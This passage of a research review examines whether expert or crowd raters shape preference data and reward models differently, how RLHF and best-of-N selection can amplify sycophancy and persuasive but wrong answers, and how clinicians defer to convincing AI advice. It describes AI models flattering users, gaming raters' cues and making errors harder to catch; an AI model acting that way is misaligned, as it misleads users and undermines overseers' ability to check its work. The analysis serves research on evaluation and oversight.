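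MT-Bench, a set of test prompts with human judgements of six models' answers, gives more reason for doubt. Jha compared the benchmark's authors with the experts they had recruited, on 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous. The two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of these and picked opposite winners on 8.5%. Neither group was a crowd, yet they picked opposite winners almost as often as the experts and crowd raters did in MultiPref.

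Many disagreements between raters are about things a degree doesn't settle, such as length and formatting. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters disagreed in about 39% of MultiPref's comparisons, and examined a sample of 50 to see why. Length was a cause in 38% of the sample, formatting in 20%, and factual or other errors in only 14%. However, the sample doesn't separate expert from crowd raters, and it can't reveal errors that every rater missed, since those cause no disagreement. If most raters overlook mistakes in confident text, the 14% understates how often the answers were wrong.

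Neither dataset has an independent record of which answers were correct, and the experts' choices can't substitute for one because experts also make mistakes. *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) examined medical sentences that experts and crowd workers had labelled differently. Some were ambiguous under the guidelines, and for some the experts' labels appeared to be wrong. MultiPref can show where experts and crowd raters choose different winners, but not which group is more accurate, and it doesn't measure calibration.

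### Why the ranking stayed the same

Despite these disagreements, the experts and crowd raters in MultiPref ranked the six models in the same order. The two groups in MT-Bench also agreed on the order of its six models.

Experts and crowd raters can disagree on individual comparisons and still rank models in the same order, because a ranking uses averages. Suppose one model takes part in 1,000 comparisons, and the two groups pick opposite winners in 92 of them. If the experts favour the model in 50 of those and the crowd raters favour it in the other 42, most of the disagreements cancel out, and its win rate differs by only 0.8 percentage points between the groups. The order of the models changes only if this difference is larger than the gap between two neighbours in the ranking.

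In MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd labels changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The gaps between models in neighbouring ranks were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimated that the two models only 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping ranks. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples.

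Models in a longer ranking are closer together. If ten models were evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, the chance that at least one would move in the ranking would rise to 86%, and with twenty models it would be above 99.9%. This calculation assumes that the shifts for different models are independent and follow a bell curve, which six models are too few to test well. Even so, it is a good reason not to treat the identical rankings as proof that the choice of raters is unimportant.

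In one medical study, the ranking of systems did change with the rater, although the study compared specialists with AI raters rather than with a crowd. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had both groups compare the same answers to doctors' questions. They generally agreed on which system was best but differed on the order of the others. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8.

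### AI raters and the crowd

An AI rater's agreement with people depends partly on who those people are. Jha had three openly available models judge a sample of MultiPref comparisons, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. All three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts' majority. The differences were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points on comparisons where the model gave the same verdict in both orders.

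The result is less firm than it looks from these figures. With the method Jha had chosen in advance as the main one, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and the margin of error included zero for two of the three models. The models were also unreliable, reversing their verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped, and the least consistent model leaned most towards the crowd. Jha suggests that the models may have learned crowd raters' preferences from their training data, but couldn't test this without knowing what data the developers had used.

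*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) found a larger difference in two professions. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared 25 pairs of answers in their field, as did GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Lay raters agreed with GPT-4 about 80% of the time. The gap between 64% and 80% is only four of the 25 pairs.

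The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told people what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. A dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and praised how closely an answer followed the instructions. It also tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, while the experts often wanted less detail so that patients wouldn't feel overwhelmed. Professional knowledge affected these ratings because the experts saw risks that weren't apparent from the quality of the writing.

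Something similar appears in law. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) put questions about contracts to eight language models and compared their answers with those of lay people and legal professionals from elite law schools. Most of the models gave answers closer to those of the lay people. Like them, the models answered that hidden fees were unfair but that courts would still enforce the contract.

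*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare pairs of research reports written by AI systems, then recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing to judge ten of the same pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other. Ten pairs is a very small sample, and the margin of error runs from 54% to 80%. An AI rater's agreement with experts needs to be compared with the experts' agreement among themselves, because 68% alone could mean a poor rater or a hard question.

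### What a reward model might learn from each group

Disagreements between experts and crowd raters that cancel out in a model ranking can still affect a reward model, because it learns from individual comparisons. Suppose one model writes long answers and another writes short ones, and half of the prompts are medical and half are general. Crowd raters prefer the long answer 70% of the time on both kinds of prompt. Experts prefer it 90% of the time on general prompts but only 50% of the time on medical ones, where they notice mistakes in the extra text. The model that writes long answers wins 70% of its comparisons with either group, so the ranking is the same.

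By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on the crowd's ratings would score long answers about 0.85 higher on every prompt. One trained on the experts' ratings would score them about 2.2 higher on general prompts and no higher on medical ones. RLHF would therefore encourage long medical answers only if it used the crowd's reward model.

This depends on the two groups disagreeing in a consistent way. If their disagreements are random, a reward model trained on enough comparisons will mostly average them out. Its scores will be closer together but won't favour either group's taste. Jha expects the choice of rater pool to affect reward models but calls this a conjecture, having tested only AI raters. *Whose Gold?* is also a preprint by one independent researcher, who plans to release the code and data only once a journal or conference accepts it. Jha did set decision rules before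 running the analyses, and reports both a smaller run that failed to meet them and an explanation that turned out to be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, once with the majority label for each pair of answers and once with every rater's label. In both cases, the models favoured one answer about as strongly when the raters disagreed as when they agreed. Pooling expert and crowd labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model's scores will reflect disagreement between raters.

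The obvious experiment is to train one model on expert labels and another on crowd labels for the same answers, then compare the two models. Searches of the preprint literature found no study that does this. *ResponseRank* comes close by training reward models on MultiPref, but it picks one of the four labels at random for each comparison, which mixes expert and crowd labels.

MultiPref already identifies which labels came from experts, so a researcher could train one model on expert labels and another on crowd labels without collecting new comparisons. Testing both models against either group's labels would favour the model trained on that group's labels. To establish which group's ratings produce the more accurate model, the researcher would need to test both on questions with independently verified answers.

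## The argument that ratings select for persuasive answers

Without that experiment, the case that ratings favour persuasive answers rests on inference. People can reward only what they notice, and they often fail to notice convincing mistakes, so a model trained on their ratings should learn to make more such mistakes. Researchers have tested these steps separately and found more support for some than for others. Even if every step holds, training on ratings can still make a model more accurate.

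### Accuracy, persuasiveness and preference

An answer is accurate if it is correct by a standard that doesn't depend on the rater's impression, such as a proof, a measurement or a set of unit tests. It is persuasive to the extent that it makes a rater more confident that it is correct. If a rater gives a claim a 30% chance of being true before reading the answer and 80% afterwards, the answer has raised the rater's confidence by 50 percentage points, whether or not the claim is true. A preference is a rater's choice of one answer over another, for any reason.

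An answer can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that at least two of the 23 guests at a party share a birthday, and the rater assumes that it's unlikely. A model writes three answers:

- **"Slightly more than half."** This is accurate, since the probability is 50.7%. But it gives no reasons, so the rater neither believes it nor likes it.
- **"There are 23 guests and 365 days, so the chance is 23/365, or about 6%."** This is wrong, but the calculation makes the rater more confident that the chance is small.
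- **"Not very likely, but it would be a great icebreaker! Ask everyone to line up by birthday."** This is also wrong, and it leaves the rater's belief where it was. The rater enjoys it most and picks it over the other two.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that language models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs, but their arguments against those beliefs tended to win pairwise comparisons of quality. Researchers can also measure persuasiveness without considering truth. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) prompts an AI rater not to check facts and to score how strongly each message makes it want to adopt an answer, based on qualities such as clarity, plausibility and "confident framing".

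### The four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Raters can reward only what they perceive, so a mistake that nobody notices costs an answer nothing.
2. Checking takes effort, so raters lean on cues that are quicker to judge, such as confidence, length and citations.
3. A reward model trained on the raters' picks learns to give those cues a high score.
4. Optimisation against the reward model finds answers that are rich in the cues.

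If all four are true, training will make answers more persuasive. Whether it also makes them less accurate depends on how often the persuasive answers are correct.

### What raters notice

Raters can reward only what they perceive, but testing and feedback can change what they perceive. A rater who runs a program can see whether it crashes, and a rater who learns which earlier answers were correct can decide how far to trust the next one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer.

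In one of the experiments, the adviser was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In the fifth, it argued against the correct answer the student had felt surest about. When students learned the correct answer after every conversation, the adviser with the good record talked 67% of them out of their answer, and the one with the bad record only 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback therefore helped students distrust an adviser that had been wrong, but it also left them open to being misled by one that had been right. Raters who compare answers to questions with no known solution don't get this feedback.

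Checking is also slow. Suppose that judging by confident tone takes 20 seconds and identifies the correct answer 70% of the time, while a full check takes ten minutes and is right 95% of the time. In ten minutes, a rater can make 30 quick judgements and get 21 right, or make one careful judgement. Relying on cues like tone can therefore be sensible. It becomes a problem when a model in training can add the cue without making the answer more accurate.

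People with technical training use cues too. For *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), 25 AI researchers compared persuasive dialogues without knowing which method had produced them. Their comments indicated that explicit calculations gave "a sense of authority" even when readers hadn't fully verified them. The dialogues were attempts at persuasion rather than answers to factual questions, so the comments don't show how many errors this cue led the researchers to miss.

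It is less clear which cues work in general. The experiment on assertive wording by Hosking and colleagues suggests that confidence does. But in the 3,563 conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, the odds of a persuasion attempt succeeding were 0.56 times as high when the adviser appealed to authority, and 1.55 times as high when the adviser used flattery. The link with flattery remained when the researchers looked only at the adviser's first message and accounted for what the participant had written before it, a check on whether advisers might just flatter people who are already coming round. The researchers still don't treat the link as proof of cause and effect.

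### What the reward model learns

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether reward models learn such cues. It studied five features of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to have more of it, then rewrote the results to have less. The two rewrites formed a pair that differed mainly in that feature. Four openly available reward models scored the pairs. People also judged 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority of three judgements decided each pair.

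The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the pairs. They were closest to people's on list formatting, which both strongly favoured.

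The training data offers a partial explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the dataset behind all four reward models. When only one answer was formatted as a list, it won 65.5% of the time. If formatting were the only difference between such answers, the Bradley–Terry formula would score the list 0.64 higher. But answers with lists may also have been better in other ways, and a reward model trained only on raters' picks can learn to reward the formatting when raters chose the answer for its content. The same could happen with jargon. Answers with jargon won 54.4% of the comparisons where only one answer contained it. When the researchers separated these features from the rest of the answer, the models still rewarded jargon much more than people did.

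This supports the claim that reward models learn cues, but it complicates the rest of the argument. The people in the study mostly disliked padding and jargon, so a model trained to produce them would score higher without becoming more persuasive. Wen and colleagues point out that such reward hacking does less harm, because people can recognise a bad answer and reject it. For a model to mislead raters, its answers have to exploit weaknesses that the raters share with the reward model. Susceptibility to flattery is more likely to be a shared weakness, since the reward models favoured agreement with the user about as often as people did. Three commercial models acting as AI raters chose the more agreeable answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

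The study did not measure whether answers were correct. Its five features also don't include confidence or citations, although Gehrmann's survey lists confident-sounding answers among the things reward models may overvalue. Crowd raters from Prolific judged four of the features, while the authors judged vagueness because those questions required knowledge of language research. None of these people produced the training labels, so some of the gap between people and reward models could be a difference between two groups of raters.

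Developers can also correct a reward model by training it on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is always marked as worse. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, the preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to about 45%, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a standard benchmark. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, because the reward models had not favoured those more than people did.

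### What optimisation finds

A reward model's taste affects users only if training brings out more of what it likes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. The simplest case is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and developers keep the one with the highest score. Let g be 1 if an answer has some property, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and 0 if it doesn't. Let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Selection then changes the frequency of the property by

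N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The property becomes more common if answers that have it are overrepresented near the top of the scores, and rarer if they are underrepresented there. RLHF follows a similar rule. When optimisation is weak, the direction depends only on whether answers with the property score higher on average. If the model almost never writes such answers, there is little for training to amplify.

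Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, openly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions, but it made the model more truthful on the rest, which were the majority.

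Raters can prefer flattering answers in most comparisons without producing a reward model that favours them on average. Suppose a flattering answer wins 60% of comparisons with nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of comparisons with the tenth, which is excellent. Raters then pick the flattering answer 54% of the time overall. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the two win rates into reward differences of 0.41 and −4.60, so the flattering answer's average lead is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

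Optimising for persuasion can also help people find the truth if someone argues back. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges became more accurate as two opposing debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single consultant became more persuasive. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser. In an ordinary preference comparison, the rater sees two answers, but neither points out the other's mistakes, so the rater is closer to a judge listening to a single consultant.

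### Whether accurate answers are more convincing

The argument would matter much less if correct answers were usually more convincing than wrong ones, and there is good reason to expect that they are. A correct explanation fits with other things the rater knows, while a false one usually needs false statements to support it, and the rater may catch one of them. When the AI advisers in Jones and colleagues' study argued for a wrong answer, 94% of their conversations contained a false claim, compared with 7% when they argued for the right one.

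Even so, true answers were not reliably more persuasive. In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question the student had felt unsure about, and the adviser always argued for the answer the student had not chosen. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when that answer was false and 76% of the time when it was true, a difference that chance could explain. The students were right 51% of the time before these conversations and 47% afterwards.

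Advisers gained more from arguing for the truth when people began with a firm opinion. In the fourth experiment, participants were about 90% confident in their answers before an adviser disagreed with them. Human advisers persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. AI advisers persuaded 78% and 63%, though the evidence that these two rates really differ was weaker. An AI could therefore talk most people out of a correct answer they had held confidently.

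Another experiment suggests that true answers are more persuasive because of the arguments given for them. In the early conversations, AI advisers persuaded students who received no feedback much more often when arguing for true answers than for false ones (81% against 48%). A bare message stating which answer was correct was no more persuasive when it was true than when it was false (25% against 32%). However, each adviser was either always right or always wrong, so the effect of a true claim is hard to separate from the effect of a consistently truthful adviser. The advisers were also instructed to persuade, whereas a model's mistakes on ordinary questions usually don't result from instructions to defend a wrong answer.

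### A worked model of one rater

A simple calculation can show how much the link between truth and persuasion matters. Suppose a rater gives each answer the score

S = aA + bP + noise.

A is how accurate the answer is, and P is how persuasive it is to a reader who doesn't check it. Both are normally distributed across the answers the model might write, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. The weights a and b set how strongly the rater responds to A and P. The noise has variance 1 and is unrelated to either A or P.

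The model writes 16 answers, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The part of this lead that carries over to accuracy depends on the covariance of A and S, which is a + bρ. The a comes from the rater's own perception of accuracy, and bρ comes from persuasive answers that also tend to be accurate, or inaccurate if ρ is negative. The expected gain in accuracy is therefore

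1.77 × (a + bρ) / sd(S), where sd(S) = √(a² + b² + 2abρ + 1).

If accuracy and persuasiveness are unrelated (ρ = 0), selection by a rater who responds more to persuasiveness (a = 0.4, b = 0.8) raises accuracy by 0.53 standard deviations and persuasiveness by 1.05. For an expert with the two weights swapped, accuracy rises by 1.05 and persuasiveness by 0.53. Both raters improve the answers, but the first achieves only half the expert's gain in accuracy.

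If persuasive answers tend to be wrong, with ρ = −0.6, the first rater lowers accuracy by about 0.12, while the expert still raises it by about 0.83. Since sd(S) is always positive, selection does harm exactly when

a + bρ < 0, or equivalently ρ < −a/b.

The first rater's choices make answers less accurate on average when ρ falls below −0.5, while the expert's would do so only if ρ fell below −2, which is impossible for a correlation. In this model, a rater who gives accuracy at least as much weight as persuasiveness can never make answers less accurate on average. The same condition applies to RLHF, whose theoretical optimum shifts accuracy by (a + bρ)/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

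Hiring more raters doesn't remove the problem. Averaging their scores reduces the noise, but if they all respond to the same cues, the selection follows those cues more closely. Without any noise, the first rater's loss of accuracy at ρ = −0.6 grows from 0.12 to 0.22.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the weights are invented. The experiments by Jones and colleagues give a rough idea of ρ for AI advisers. Assuming true and false claims were equally common, the success rates imply a correlation between truth and persuasion of about −0.07 when people were unsure and 0.16 when they were confident. Both are well above −0.5, so ratings probably don't make answers less accurate in general. The risk is greater on questions like the one about birthdays, where the correct answer sounds wrong.

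Selection can also weaken a helpful correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy. If ρ starts at 0.6, it falls to about 0.44 among the answers that the first rater picks as the best of 16, because an answer can be picked for being very persuasive without being very accurate. Persuasiveness may therefore be a less reliable sign of accuracy than it was at the start when raters compare answers from a model that has already been trained.

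### More accurate and harder to check

A model can improve while its mistakes become harder to catch. Suppose training raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 75%, but also raises the false approval rate (the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct) from 30% to 50%. Raters approve 90% of correct answers before and after training.

| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
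|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 75 |
| Correct and approved | 54 | 67.5 |
| Wrong and approved | 12 | 12.5 |
| All approved answers | 66 | 80 |

Approval rises from 66% to 80%, while approved wrong answers hardly change as a share of all answers. About 84% of approved answers are now correct, up from 82%, so people who rely on them are slightly better off. But the rater now misses half of the remaining wrong answers, which is worse for anyone trying to find them.

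Developers can't tell from approval alone whether a model has become more accurate or just more persuasive. If the share of correct answers had stayed at 60% while the false approval rate rose to 50%, approval would still have gone up from 66% to 74%.

The false approval rate can also rise without the model becoming more persuasive. Suppose 15 of the original 40 wrong answers were so obviously wrong that raters approved none of them, and raters approved 12 of the other 25. If training fixes only those 15, the false approval rate rises from 30% to 48%, even though the remaining wrong answers are unchanged. For this reason, Wen and colleagues compare false approval rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

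### What expertise could change

Expertise could make a rater better at perceiving accuracy (a larger a), harder to sway (a smaller b), or both. The two changes have different effects in the single-rater model. The table gives the expected gain in accuracy when the rater picks the best of 16 answers.

| Rater | ρ = −0.6 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rater (a = 0.4, b = 0.8) | −0.12 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
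| Harder to sway (a = 0.4, b = 0.4) | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Better at perceiving accuracy (a = 0.8, b = 0.8) | 0.46 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| Both (a = 0.8, b = 0.4) | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.24 |

Raters who perceive accuracy better choose better answers in every column. Being harder to sway prevents harm when persuasive answers tend to be wrong, but lowers the gain when they tend to be right, because the rater then ignores a useful clue. A sceptical expert who can't find the mistakes may therefore choose worse answers than a trusting crowd rater. When ρ is 0.6, the crowd rater does nearly as well as even the best expert in the table.

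Expertise might also change only which cues persuade a rater, and leave both weights the same. A crowd rater might trust a confident tone, while an expert dismisses the tone but trusts a derivation, a technical term or a reference to a known result. This can still help if the expert's cues are better evidence of accuracy. With the original rater's weights, the gain is 0.80 when the cues have a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy, compared with 0.53 when they are unrelated to it. But the advantage lasts only while wrong answers remain less likely to have those cues. If experts approve derivations without working through them, training on their ratings rewards a model for writing derivations that look right, and a mistake within a derivation is much harder for anyone else to find.

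## Whether expert raters choose persuasive answers over accurate ones

Expert raters rarely choose an answer they consider less accurate. They are easier to mislead when they haven't noticed a mistake, especially if the answer comes with evidence that seems to support it. Length, completeness and formatting also affect their choices. It is still unclear how often a persuasive wrong answer beats a plain correct one, because none of the main studies tests this directly.

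### What a decisive study needs

A decisive study needs three things:

- **Qualified raters**, who judge answers in their own field.
- **An independent standard of correctness**, such as an answer key, which doesn't come from the raters.
- **Separate variation in persuasiveness**, so that researchers can tell whether raters respond to how convincing an answer is or to whether it is correct.

Such a study could use the earlier example of the kidney patient with nerve pain. Researchers would write four answers, two with the correct dose of gabapentin and two with a dose that is too high. One answer of each kind would be plain, and the other would have confident wording and a citation. Kidney specialists would then choose between pairs of answers without being told which were correct.

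Suppose the specialists choose the answer with the wrong dose 20% of the time when both answers are plain, and 30% of the time when only the wrong answer is persuasive. The persuasive features would then account for the extra 10 percentage points. The researchers could also ask the specialists to mark any errors after each choice, to separate those who missed the wrong dose from those who saw it and still chose the answer.

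The study would need about 300 comparisons of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, and more if each specialist judged many pairs.

### When clinicians see a difference in accuracy

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 preference comparisons of medical answers from 13 language models. The raters were more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries, who didn't know which model had written which answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities, with −1 or below meaning a clinically meaningful failure.

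Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. The clinicians' individual choices suggest a weaker conclusion. In about 5,160 comparisons, the same clinician had scored both answers, so we can check whether the chosen answer had the higher score.

| Score of the chosen answer | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the rejected answer | 61.0% | 54.0% |
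| The same | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Lower than the rejected answer | 2.1% | 4.0% |

When the clinicians considered one answer more accurate, they chose it about 97% of the time, and when they considered one less harmful, they chose it about 93% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the chosen answer was no more accurate than the other in 39% of comparisons, but nearly all of these were ties in accuracy, where choosing the clearer answer is not a mistake.

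The 97% figure probably overstates how well the clinicians did. Each clinician supplied both the choice and the accuracy scores, so a mistake the clinician missed would affect neither. Clinicians may also have scored an answer as more accurate because they liked it, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of crowd raters. The clinicians also agreed less about accuracy than about qualities such as fairness, which is another reason not to treat their accuracy scores as definitive.

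Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features of the answers predicted the clinicians' choices. On a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction), accuracy and harmlessness scores together reached 0.55, while length, clarity and completeness reached 0.59. A model with all the features reached 0.73, so the two groups overlap heavily. The researchers call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, but completeness can matter for safety, as when an answer leaves out a dangerous drug interaction.

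The paper also describes a negative association between how much clinicians preferred a model and how safe they rated it, but the evidence is weak. Among longer answers, the correlation between a model's preference score and its ratings was 0.01 for accuracy and −0.14 for harmlessness. Among shorter answers, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.25. One chart shows a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the rate of harmlessness failures, but the correlation calculated from the paper's values for 12 models is only about −0.06.

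One of the paper's main examples compares the most preferred model, which had an 18.0% rate of harmlessness failures, with the second most preferred, a "more conservative" model with a 7.2% rate. The models were also given different questions. Those that could read images received more heart traces (ECGs), and 87% of the answers about ECGs failed on accuracy, so a model's average rating depends partly on which cases it received.

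The finding about length is more relevant to persuasion. Winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, and longer answers failed on accuracy about twice as often as shorter ones (50% versus 24%). But the longer answer in a pair wasn't necessarily less accurate, because difficult cases may lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

Elhassan and colleagues take their results to mean that expert knowledge doesn't weaken the appeal of fluent writing. Their study had no lay raters, so it can't show whether the clinicians were more or less swayed by it than other people.

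### Why experts choose longer answers

In an older study, *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired people with degrees and experience in seven fields, including biology, economics and law. The experts read questions from Reddit, compared answers written by people or by an early version of GPT-3, and wrote a paragraph explaining each choice. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

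Always picking the longer answer matched the experts' choice in 68% of 129 pairs, compared with 69% for a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained to predict human preferences. Two experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time. In similar data from crowd raters, the longer answer won only 52% to 57% of the time, though the questions and models were different.

The experts' explanations suggest that they were looking for complete answers, which are often longer. Xu and colleagues examined 50 explanations from experts and 50 from crowd raters who had judged answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI model. Experts based their choice on completeness in 12 explanations, and crowd raters did so in 6. Crowd raters based their choice on conciseness or specific detail more often than experts did. Both groups most often based their choice on ease of understanding.

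Preferring complete answers can lead an expert to reward a doubtful claim. One question was why people go bald on the top of the head but not the sides. The expert chose the model's answer because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes, while the human answer gave only one theory. The environmental cause, that the sides of the head get less sun, is questionable. The expert did notice that neither answer mentioned genetics.

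The same explanations are also some of the best evidence that experts pay more attention to facts than lay raters do. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of 50 explanations, and the crowd raters in 20 of 50. One expert rejected an answer about blood clots because it wrongly implied that blood thinners break clots down. The dietitians and psychologists studied by Szymanski and colleagues also noticed risks that GPT-4, whose choices resembled those of lay raters, often missed. However, the WebGPT raters didn't have to explain their choices and wrote much less, so they may have noticed errors they didn't mention.

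Experts sometimes object to long answers. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who edited a model's replies to patients generally found them accurate and complete but needlessly long. The model stretched one or two sentences of advice into several paragraphs, which the doctors thought could confuse patients. They also disliked its formal, textbook-like tone. Because they were preparing replies for patients to read, they may have been less tolerant of extra text than raters who only pick the better of two answers.

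According to the research review in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), health professionals in several blinded studies also preferred models' answers to physicians' answers, citing clarity, completeness, correctness and empathy. Without an answer key, it is hard to know whether the models' answers were more correct or only seemed so.

### Formatting in professional work

Formatting can affect experts' choices even when they have plenty of time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on spreadsheets, reports, slide decks and other work from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared the models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, far longer than raters usually spend on a preference comparison.

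Claude Opus 4.1 achieved the best result, with graders judging 47.6% of its work to be as good as or better than the human version. It did especially well on appearance, including document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5's strength was accuracy, which here included following instructions and calculating correctly. When GPT-5 lost to the human professional, the main reason was formatting.

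The study doesn't establish that the better-looking model beat the more accurate one. Graders compared each model's work with a human professional's, not with the other model's. Claude's advantage was in files such as PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, while GPT-5 did better on plain text. The researchers ran Claude through its consumer interface to use its file-creation features. The tasks had no answer key, so the evidence about accuracy came from the graders' explanations.

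The researchers later came close to testing the effect of formatting on its own. They instructed GPT-5 to inspect its files for layout problems, avoid unusual characters and keep its text short. This removed the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and cut the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. But the researchers also told the model to check that its work was correct and complete, so better formatting may not explain the whole increase.

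Formatting is also part of doing this kind of work well. A consultant can't give a client a slide with half the text missing, even if every number is right. The graders would have been wrong to choose a neat spreadsheet with wrong totals over an untidy one with correct totals, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Two expert graders gave the same verdict only 71% of the time, even after an hour with each comparison. New experts also reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. They judged GPT-5's version better in 23% of their ratings, bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and acceptable but weaker in most of the rest.

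Some researchers have since used these tasks without expert graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge the work. It and two other models gave the same verdict in 72% to 77% of comparisons, but all three could overrate well-presented work.

### Doctors given wrong advice

The clearest evidence that convincing support can mislead experts comes from a study with an answer key. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. For every question, the physician followed three steps:

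1. Choose an answer without help.
2. See the answer chosen by CORA, an AI system, together with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and judge whether each passage supports CORA's answer.
3. Keep or change the original answer.

CORA gave only its chosen option and the passages, so the physicians weren't responding to fluent or confident prose. The researchers also hid the sources' names so that a famous textbook wouldn't give an answer extra authority. The physicians knew they were evaluating an AI tool, but the researchers didn't tell them that some of its answers were wrong.

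CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% overall, but the effect of its advice depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported it.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician was wrong: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong and the physician was right: physician kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

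The physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when the evidence for a wrong answer looked good, but in only 2 of 25 when it didn't. They had already found the correct answer on their own, so they didn't simply lack the knowledge.

Trusting the passages was still sensible on average. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who judged a question thought that a passage supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. Because the passages were usually useful evidence, they were also convincing when the answer was wrong. A passage can cover the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues found that the physicians couldn't reliably tell the difference.

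The study doesn't prove that the apparent support caused physicians to switch, because the researchers didn't assign good or bad passages at random. Physicians judged the passages themselves after seeing CORA's answer, so one who was already starting to doubt their original choice may have read the passages more generously. The results for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions, and the 35% figure has a margin of error that puts it between 17% and 53%.

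Other research on wrong advice fits the same pattern. Chanda and colleagues mention a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made even clinicians trained in AI literacy less accurate. In another, heatmaps on medical images made radiologists quicker to defer to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. Even randomly chosen citations made people without relevant expertise trust an answer more.

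Following advice is different from rating it, though. A physician given only one recommendation can abandon a correct answer because no one has argued for it. A rater making a preference comparison may see a correct answer next to the wrong one, which could make the mistake easier to spot.

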